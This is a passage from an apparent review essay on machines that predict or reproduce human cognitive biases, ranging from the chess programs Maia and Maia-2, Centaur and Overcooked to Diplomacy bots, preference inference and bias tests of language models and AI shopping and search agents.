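One argument for replicating human biases is that they might help machines learn from few examples, as they seem to help people. Gulati and colleagues cite a spam filter with two such biases built in. People who hear "if it rains, the match is off" tend to assume that if the match is off, it rained, and that if it doesn't rain, the match is on. Neither follows, but a filter that made similar inferences beat the leading methods when trained on only a small, biased set of messages. This is again Gigerenzer's argument that a crude assumption can reduce the total error when data are scarce. It supports choosing assumptions that help, whether or not people make them.

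Manir and Oates (2025), in *One Model, Two Minds*, went further and reproduced several biases in one program. They used a standard test of whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In the program, a fast network answers from habit, a slower one corrects it, and a third part mixes the two answers:

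answer = g × slow answer + (1 − g) × fast answer

When the researchers raised the number representing tiredness, g fell and the program relied more on habit. The program also showed versions of anchoring, framing and priming, though some only loosely resemble the human effects. "Anchoring" here means only that the fast network keeps giving the answer it learned first, and no number sways it. The biases also did not improve accuracy. The full program got about 90% right in situations it had not met in training, compared with 50% or less for versions missing some of its parts, because it could override its habits.

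Humanlike errors in a machine are more useful when somebody wants the errors themselves. A psychologist may want to study them, a teacher to anticipate them, and a chess player to face an opponent that makes them.

### Maia

Chess engines have beaten the best human players for about 20 years, so they make dispiriting opponents. Chess websites usually weaken them by limiting how far ahead they search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this makes an engine play like a weaker person. They counted how often each engine chose the same move as the person who had faced that position in a game against another person on Lichess.

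Stockfish, a leading chess engine, matched people's moves 33% to 41% of the time, and limiting its search did not make it a better match for weaker players. The strongest version was generally the best at predicting even beginners' moves, though it plays far better than they do. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched people's moves up to 46% of the time, but each version matched players of different levels about equally well.

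The researchers then built Maia, which has the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in a different rating band, from 1100 to 1900. (The average on Lichess is about 1500.) Each version learns which move a person at that level will play, while Leela's network learns which move is likely to win. Maia doesn't search ahead. When the researchers added a search, its predictions became less accurate by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search found good moves that people miss.

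| Program | Best match with people's moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, shallow search (depth 5) | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, deeper search (depth 15) | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

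Maia also predicted people's bad moves better than Leela did, so its errors are human-like in the sense that matters here. But it copies a group's typical errors better than the variation among players. If 60% of players spot a threat and 40% miss it, a program that always plays the most popular move will never make that mistake. Goldberg's models of clinicians left out noise in the same way.

A coach needs warning when a student is about to go wrong. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained another network to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. It predicted them much better than simpler methods, and it doesn't have to play bad moves itself to do so.

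The nine original Maias were separate programs, and their predictions were sometimes inconsistent. They might predict that players rated 1300 would find the right move in a position, that players rated 1400 would miss it, and that players rated 1500 would find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It matched 53.3% of players' moves on average across three broad levels of skill, compared with 51.4% for the best original Maia, 44.5% for Leela and 40.4% for Stockfish. A teacher would care more that the predicted chance of playing the right move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maias. A program that models how players improve could show a student what to learn next instead of the move a champion would make.

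### Centaur

In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, as Maia predicts their moves in chess. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, covering more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. The experiments included gambles, memory tests and games in which people learn by trial and error which option pays best. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, to predict each person's next choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices.

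The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data. It was more accurate than the original Llama and, in almost every experiment, more accurate than the specialised models psychologists had built for the task. It still did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for instance by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

Critics accept that Centaur fits the data but dispute what the fit shows. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour, not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people choose. The same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that did not come from people. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven.

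The lack of a mechanism matters most to psychologists who want an explanation. A designer who only needs to predict what customers will choose can use a model that explains nothing. But the digits are a warning for designers too, because a good fit to past experiments is weak evidence that a model will predict well in a new kind of situation. Without a mechanism, it is hard to tell in advance where the predictions will fail.

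### Strong players with weak partners

Predictions of human error are most obviously useful to a machine that shares a task with a person. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), using two forms of team chess. In one, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner makes it. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses a move with it. In either game, a sacrifice that works only with five exact follow-up moves is a bad idea if the partner won't find them.

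The weak partner on both sides was the Maia trained on players rated 1100. On one side the strong partner was Leela, and on the other it was one of three programs designed to allow for Maia's mistakes:

- One looked two moves ahead (one by each side), considered who might be making each move, and used Maia to predict the weak players' moves and Leela to judge the results.
- One was Leela with extra training in the team games.
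- One was Maia with a search added.

All three beat Leela in both games. Counting a draw as half a win, the program that looked two moves ahead scored 66% in the coin-toss game, and Maia with a search scored 60% at hand and brain. Yet they were far weaker than Leela at ordinary chess. Without a partner, the program that looked ahead scored 14% against Leela, and Maia with a search scored 0.5%.

The moves show how this happened. In the coin-toss games, each move by the program that looked ahead reduced its side's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela, so Leela played better. But the program's weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. This 0.84-point advantage outweighed the 0.21 points the program gave up on its own moves. Some of the advantage came from helping its partner and some from setting traps for Leela's partner.

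Being weak or human-like was not enough. When Maia chose all of its side's moves, it scored only 40% against the team of Leela and Maia at hand and brain. Knowing the partner's style also mattered. Hamade and colleagues paired the look-ahead program with imitations of 23 individual Lichess players, whose moves it predicted using a general Maia. It was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23, though its median score fell to 53%. Programs trained with Maia lost when their partner was a weakened Stockfish, which was about as strong as Maia but had different faults. No people took part in any of these games, so the results depend on how well Maia imitates people.

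There is some evidence that a machine can make better choices if it sometimes plays the human-like move. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) paired a Maia with a Leela of similar strength and had a third program choose between them when they disagreed. Against a version of Stockfish, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone 35%. The pair scored 54% when the third program had learned by trial and error which of them to follow in which positions. As with SOFAI's planners, the gain came from combining programs with different weaknesses. It shrank with a stronger Leela and disappeared in the two most unequal teams.

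### Overcooked

A player can fairly safely assume that an opponent will play perfectly, because any mistake is a bonus, but assuming the same of a partner can be disastrous. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a move earns both players 8 points if the partner responds well and only 1 if not. Suppose there is also a safe move worth 5. The ambitious move is better only if the partner responds well more than four times in seven, but a program that has practised only with copies of itself will choose it every time.

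Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and then plate and serve it. Some programs trained with copies of themselves or with other programs, and another trained with a simple model of human play. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and built this model from half of them. They built a second model from the other half to stand in for a person when they tested the programs. They also tried the first model as the machine partner, so that the machine did what a person would do.

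The programs trained with one another did very well together but much worse with a simulated person. The imitator usually did somewhat better with the simulated person. The best partner was the program trained with the human model. That program had learned to get the highest score given what people do.

In a further test with 60 real people, the program trained with the human model did best in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in the simulations, perhaps because real people adapt. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the programs trained among themselves would go round in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

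A machine's model of its partner helps only if it is reasonably accurate. When Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program a slightly wrong model of its partner, the program got stuck in loops and sometimes did much worse than a planner that assumed a perfect partner.

Practice with varied partners might matter more than human data as such. The researchers thought this unlikely but did not rule it out. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a program trained to cope with many ways of sharing the work played with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Its average score was higher than people got with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant. But the variety has to include partners who want something other than the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person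 who dislikes onions and tries to make tomato soup, in a game where onion soup scores better. A program trained with a range of skilled partners added onions to the pot anyway, and the mixed soup earned no points.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe, and hardly anyone wins without help from rivals. In the version without messages, players have to signal their intentions through their moves. A program trained only on games against itself may play well by its own conventions but fail to cooperate with people, who have different ones.

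Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, addressed this with a method from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Each player in their model tries to maximise:

expected reward − λ × (distance from human play)

The distance measures how far the player's probabilities for each move differ from those of a network trained to imitate people. (Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) λ sets how much the distance counts. The best policy then gives each move a probability proportional to:

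(probability that a person plays it) × exp(expected reward / λ)

Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, but the unusual move's expected reward is 0.1 higher. With λ at 1, a player following the formula makes the unusual move 11% of the time. With λ at 0.1 the figure is 23%, and with λ at 0.01 it is over 99.9%. So a high λ gives a player who mostly follows human habit, and a low λ gives one who mostly goes for the reward. (Quantilizers, a safety proposal that also ties a machine to what people would do, have a different purpose.)

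The resulting program, Diplodocus, predicted other players' moves using values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, a range that covers both calculated and habitual play. It chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001, which did very little to keep them close to human play. The exception was the first turn, when it used 0.01 to make its openings look more like people's.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. With seven players, an equal share of the points would be about 14%.

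| Player | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, trained with higher λ | 27% | 1 |
| Top-ranked person | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus, trained with lower λ | 26% | 3 |
| Program trained to exploit an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| Program trained only against itself | 13% | 32 |

The leading programs had margins of error of around 4 points, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than the program in sixth place. The gap between all three and the self-trained program is much more convincing. Bakhtin and colleagues add that networks trained purely to imitate people tend to play worse than the people they imitate, in chess and Go as well as Diplomacy.

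Results from these games support modeling human error much more than they support building machines that make the same errors. The most successful programs predicted what people would do, including their mistakes, and used those predictions to choose well. When researchers also tested programs that only imitated people, those programs did worse. Maia remains valuable as an opponent for people and as a practice partner for other programs, but it isn't suited to finding the best move.

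### Inferring what people want

Models of human error matter even more when a machine has to work out what someone wants by watching what they do. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The usual starting point is a noisy-choice model, in which people are more likely to choose an option the more they value it, but sometimes choose a worse one. The probability of an option rises exponentially with its value:

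P(A) = exp(β × value of A) / [exp(β × value of A) + exp(β × value of B)]

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose someone values tea at 3 and coffee at 2. If β is 0, they choose at random and order tea half the time. If β is 1, they order tea 73% of the time, and if it is 3, they order it 95% of the time. As β grows without limit, they become perfectly rational and always order tea.

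A program can use this to work backwards from choices to preferences. If the person orders tea on 73 days out of 100, and β is 1, then tea is worth about 1 more to them than coffee. A program that assumed perfect rationality could explain these orders only if the person was exactly indifferent or their preference changed from day to day. After a single mistaken order of coffee, it would conclude that they like coffee at least as much as tea.

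Random slips are easier to handle than systematic errors because they tend to even out. Suppose someone prefers salad for lunch but passes a doughnut shop on the way to the salad bar and gives in to temptation 60% of the time. Over ten days they buy six doughnuts and four salads. Two programs observe these choices, and each starts by assigning equal probability to the person preferring either food. Both assume that someone who prefers doughnuts will buy them 90% of the time.

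The first program uses the noisy-choice model and assumes that someone who prefers salad mistakenly buys a doughnut only 10% of the time. After ten days, it assigns a 99% probability to the person preferring doughnuts. The second program allows for temptation and assumes that someone who prefers salad gives in 60% of the time. From the same ten lunches, it assigns a 96% probability to the person preferring salad, because someone who preferred doughnuts would rarely buy four salads. More observations would only strengthen the first program's wrong conclusion, and if it ordered lunch for this person, it would order doughnuts.

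Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), built programs that allow for errors of this kind. Their simulated people could hold false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant was open, or could put too much weight on immediate pleasure. Some foresaw their own weakness and took a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. A program that assumes rationality could not easily explain the detour, but one that allows for temptation can infer that the person wants to eat well and doesn't trust themselves. Evans and colleagues also showed such choices to real people, who explained them in much the same way.

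### When irrationality helps, and when it hides the answer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much these assumptions matter. They simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and loss aversion, and had a program infer what each one wanted. When the program treated a biased person's mistakes as random, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, though, it was enough for the program to know what kind of bias the person had, without knowing how strong it was.

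More surprisingly, a biased person's wishes can be easier to infer than a rational person's. In one of the simulations, drivers differed in how much they wanted to go fast. The drivers who planned furthest ahead all merged into the next lane in roughly the same way, whatever they wanted. Short-sighted drivers who were keen on speed swung off the road to pass the car in front, which revealed what they wanted. The program was choosing among four possible sets of wishes, so a blind guess would give the right one a probability of 25%. The program gave it about 25% on average after watching the far-sighted drivers, and about 50% after watching the most short-sighted ones.

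This works only if the program correctly models the driver as short-sighted. Chan and colleagues knew the drivers' true wishes because all the drivers were simulated. The result also doesn't support making the machine itself short-sighted, because the irrationality that helped the program learn was the driver's.

Nobody can look up a real person's true wishes, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that observing behaviour is not enough to reveal them. The person who bought six doughnuts and four salads may prefer salad and be weak-willed. They may be perfectly rational and have wanted exactly what they bought each day. Or they may always choose what they want least. If each account is filled in suitably, all three predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation cannot show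 which is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here. "This person always wants to do exactly what they do" is about as simple as an explanation can be, whereas a true account of a person has to include complicated wishes and a long list of biases. Somebody therefore has to add an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

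That limit is serious, but designers can address it by adding such assumptions, as Evans and Chan both do when they decide which biases a person might have. Most people would also agree that a choice someone regrets, or takes back once the facts are clear, is more likely to be a mistake than one they stand by. Subjects in the Linda experiments gave this kind of evidence when they accepted the conjunction rule after someone stated it. The machine's designer has to take responsibility for the assumption, because it can't come from the data.

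People also change as they learn. A new cyclist who takes the main road may not have found the quiet route yet. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the wishes of someone who starts out choosing badly and improves. They prove that some methods are guaranteed to work for some kinds of learner, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

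### What language models assume about people

Language models learn how people make decisions from their training text, and they may come to overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. A pair might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. The second option has the higher expected value, at $6, but many people would take the $5.

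When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. The models' predictions correlated only moderately with what people chose, at 0.64 at best. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what the human subjects had done.

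"Rational" here means maximising expected money. Expected utility theory does not require that, so someone who takes the $5 need not be making a mistake. But a model that wrongly predicts they will gamble will still be wrong about what they want.

The direction of the error also varies. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences* (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education and income of participants in lottery experiments. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the participants had made. Their predictions were further off in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the language the participants used every day.

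Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn an inaccurate picture of how people behave from edited text, such as books and news articles, because writers and editors remove errors. If so, records of real choices like the ones Binz and colleagues used should help. But ordinary users may not notice the problem, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally when interpreting their behavior. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o infer people's preferences from 47 choices, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those that people made from the same choices. So when the model misreads someone's wishes by assuming they acted rationally, most people who check its reasoning will probably agree with it.

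## Whether today's AI errs like people, and whether longer reasoning helps

Maia and Centaur make human-like errors because researchers trained them to. Developers of commercial language models don't aim for this, but they train their models on text that people wrote and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. Either step could pass on human biases. To check for such biases, researchers give the models tests that psychologists designed for people.

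### Turning a human test into a test for a model

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) adapted sixteen such tests. In one, from Kahneman and Tversky, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between $500 more for certain and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In a second scenario, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios offer a choice between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second, much as they do in the disease problem.

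Bini and colleagues told the model to treat the scenarios separately and to answer in a set format, with its choice, its confidence and a brief explanation. They then gave it the original questions. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they asked each question 100 times and treated each reply as a separate participant. They counted a reply as rational if it took the certain option both times and as human-like if it switched in the way people do. They counted every other reply as "other", including gambling both times, although someone who enjoys risk could do that without being inconsistent.

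A model may have seen the famous questions and their answers in training. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave a problem like Linda's to Jev, the fast decision model that returns only probabilities. Jev chose correctly all 500 times, but when given an edited version with the same logic, it chose wrongly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%. Memorisation is the obvious explanation, though the contrast doesn't prove it. They then wrote 30 more problems of this kind, and Jev got 54% of its answers wrong. It was always right on eleven of the problems and always wrong on nine. On two problems, swapping the order of the options moved its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

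Small changes around a question can also affect how biased a model appears. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Adding a neutral user message before the test question, as in an ordinary conversation, changed the measured size of the biases in all eight. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the bias score rose from 0.35 to 0.44 in the smaller Llama and fell from 0.39 to 0.29 in Claude. A score from a single isolated question is therefore a rough guide to how a model will behave in use.

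An answer can also differ from a typical human answer and still be irrational. Suppose an irrelevant high number raises a person's estimate by 20 and lowers a model's by 20. The model has not reproduced human anchoring, but the number has affected it just as much. In the disease problem, Jev's choices barely changed when the outcomes were described as deaths, with support for the certain option falling only from 100% to 97%. Yet the probability it gave the risky option rose by 34 percentage points. In an edited version, the same change of wording lowered that probability by 11 points. A program that acts only when a probability passes some threshold could behave differently in each case, even though the preferred option stayed the same.

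### Better beliefs, more human preferences

Bini and colleagues tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024, three from each of four families:

- OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2
- Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.0 Pro
- Meta's Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B

Each family has a large advanced model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. Ten of the questions were about beliefs, such as base rates and the gambler's fallacy, and six were about preferences, such as attitudes to gains and losses. These are the results for the large advanced models:

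| Model | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

As models advanced, their answers became more rational on belief questions but more human-like on preference questions. The older Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on only two belief questions, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five. On preference questions, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four.

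A forecasting task gave a similar result for beliefs. Six of the models looked at charts of a quantity that drifts at random and predicted its next values. People tend to expect a high value to persist for longer than it does. The smaller models made the same error, while the larger ones judged the persistence about right. But the larger models also overestimated persistence when they had to forecast five steps ahead, and when the researchers gave them the equation behind the chart. The equation should have helped, and it doesn't increase this error in people.

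Earlier tests of OpenAI's models also gave mixed results. INFORMS's *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025) reports that Yang Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eighteen bias tests and found human-like errors in nearly half. The models were overconfident, avoided ambiguous options and made the conjunction error, but they did not neglect base rates or commit the sunk-cost fallacy. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on questions with a calculable answer, but sometimes more biased on questions that called for judgment. This fits the split that Bini and colleagues found, though the share of human-like errors depends heavily on which tests the researchers picked.

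### Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

If human biases come from quick thinking, and a reasoning model's written steps work like slow thinking, then more steps should mean less bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short management scenarios from a large benchmark by Simon Malberg and colleagues. Five scenarios covered each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project), availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) and confirmation bias.

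Each scenario had a plain version and a version with the bias trigger added, such as an irrelevant number. The model answered both on a scale of 7 or 11 options. Kraishan then calculated

bias score = k × (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. Suppose a model's average answer on an 11-option scale is 4 without an anchor and 5.6 with a high one. The score is 1.6/10, or 0.16. A score of −0.16 would mean an equally large shift away from the anchor.

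Kraishan tested seven models. Six were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek (R1 and V3) and Qwen3, each with and without reasoning. The seventh was GPT-5.1, whose reasoning Kraishan could switch on and off. The reasoning models ran with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and zero where possible. Collecting ten answers to every version of every scenario took 12,350 calls.

In all four model families, the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was slightly larger with reasoning than without. For GPT-5.1, it was 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without. The average difference across families was 0.031, small enough to be chance. None of the models that reasoned became reliably less biased as they wrote more.

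The direction of the biases was more surprising:

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

Only anchoring went in the human direction, and it did so in all seven models. Framing, escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion went in the opposite direction in all seven. After Kraishan corrected for multiple tests, only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable.

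The weakness is that each bias was tested with only five scenarios. Asking the same five questions thousands of times shows accurately how models answer them, but gives little evidence of how they would answer a sixth. Results varied so much across the loss-aversion scenarios that the interval includes zero. Jev's results also show that the direction of a framing effect can reverse between scenarios.

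Kraishan suggests that a machine that simply maximised expected money would get a negative loss-aversion score on these questions. But a consistent maximiser should give the same answer to two versions of a question that differ only in something irrelevant, and so score zero. If Kraishan is right about the maximiser, the two versions differ in something that matters, and the negative score isn't clear evidence of a fault.

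The token limits also didn't control reasoning as intended. Claude averaged 437 tokens at the lowest limit and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 at every limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mostly wrote between 1,000 and 2,000 whatever the limit, and often exceeded the lowest one. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of a little reasoning with none, but it can't show how 20,000 tokens of reasoning would affect the results.

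Other researchers have found that reasoning models resist some biases. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports only mild anchoring in them and suggests that the other text a model writes while reasoning dilutes the anchor's influence. Takenami and colleagues saw less anchoring when reasoning models negotiated prices. Lou and Sun, however, found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were prompted to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor. Kraishan cites a study by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, resisted framing better than other models but did no better on other biases.

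Some of this conflict may come from comparing different models. A reasoning model is trained differently from an ordinary one, so its resistance to anchors may not come from the reasoning. Kraishan's comparisons within Claude Haiku 4.5 and within GPT-5.1 avoid that problem and show no benefit from reasoning.

Confidence may also affect anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which models that were confidently wrong could resist an anchor, while unconfident models were swayed by it even when they had been right. Longer reasoning tends to make models more confident, as the tests of Qwen3.8-27B showed, so it could reduce anchoring without improving the answers, though none of these studies tested that directly.

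### Nudges on shopping agents

The same question matters more when a model acts for someone. Web shops contain many nudges, design features that steer a choice without removing any options. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 AI shoppers into a simulated grocery shop to buy one of two products in each of six categories. The shoppers ran on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some versions of the shop preselected one product in each pair, and others labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product the nudge favoured, so that agents unaffected by it would choose that product half the time.

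Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, ran almost the same experiment with Jev and two similar decision models, Microsoft's Decision-1 and Liquid AI's d1. This is how often the agents bought the favoured product:

| Agent | Already selected | Satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models, no reasoning | 92% | 96% |
| Six language models, high reasoning | 86% | 98% |
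| Jev | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 | 99.4% | 96% |

On average, reasoning weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened that of the label, but models differed widely. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default had stopped affecting it. GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 99% of the time, up from 91%.

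Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects the influence of nudges rather than removing it. That is a fair summary of their results, but following the label is not obviously an error. The agents knew nothing about the buyer's tastes, and a sensible person shopping for a stranger might well go by customer satisfaction. Keeping the default is harder to defend, since nothing suggested that the preselected product was better. In a real shop, though, the seller chooses both the default and the labels, so an agent that follows either more than 90% of the time is easy to exploit.

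### Agents that search for evidence

An agent that looks things up could in principle correct its own first impressions. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with invented facts, which no model could have memorised. Their ten models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, as well as the open models Qwen3-Next, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. (The others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5.)

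In one experiment, the first page of search results held one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Listing the misleading document first raised the share of wrong answers by 26 percentage points for Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for MiniMax. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence at once, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models, so the weakness seems to lie mainly in how they gather evidence. Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the trials where it didn't open the document supporting the right answer, and in none of the trials where it did. MiniMax often gave the wrong answer even after opening that document.

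A second experiment found behaviour resembling the sunk-cost fallacy. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten steps along a line of search that led nowhere, then let them continue. Qwen3-Next switched to a better line 100% of the time with no record, 87% after an equally long record of neutral work, and 23.5% after the dead end. Most other models showed the same effect more weakly. Describing the recorded work as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. People are thought to persist partly because they feel responsible for the earlier decision, and that cause appears to be missing in the agents.

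In the third experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer, added "I'm not sure" and asked the agent to check. This cut the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 points and of GPT-5.6 Luna by 43.5, mainly because their searches found less evidence against the suggestion. It had no detectable effect on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The experiment doesn't show whether the drop came from confirmation bias or from deference to the user.

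### Prompts that try to remove bias

Bini and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, which is to tell the model to be rational. Before their questions, they added one sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Rational answers rose by about 4% on preference questions and 3% on belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help on the three questions where they tried it. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes they describe, reduced rational answers by about 29% and raised human-like ones by about 20%.

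Other warnings have also had mixed results. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which picked the first option in a list of opinions nearly 80% of the time. Debiasing prompts greatly reduced this tendency but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on tests of judgment biases such as anchoring. A warning to ignore the order of the options is easier for a model to act on than a warning about how to weigh evidence, which doesn't specify the right weight.

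Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their own leading hypothesis. When the user had made a wrong suggestion, this instruction raised accuracy by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 points for GLM-5, but lowered it by 10.5 points for MiniMax, even though MiniMax opened opposing documents more often. Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the question before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, which was not quite statistically significant.

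Research on people has found that making several estimates and averaging them can improve accuracy. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared language models' single answers with the weighted average of five estimates. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its single answer was 2%, while its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and had a weighted average of 1.9%.

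Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. The 45 comparisons planned in advance covered both the biases themselves and the effect of asking for five estimates. Eleven gave a reliable result. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth caring about. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates increased its error by about 10 points when it was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was. That is perhaps unsurprising, because the right answer is 100%, so any spread in the estimates must pull the average down. Asking for five estimates seemed to reduce anchoring sharply in Qwen3-8B but increased it in gpt-oss-120b.

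### What newer models get right

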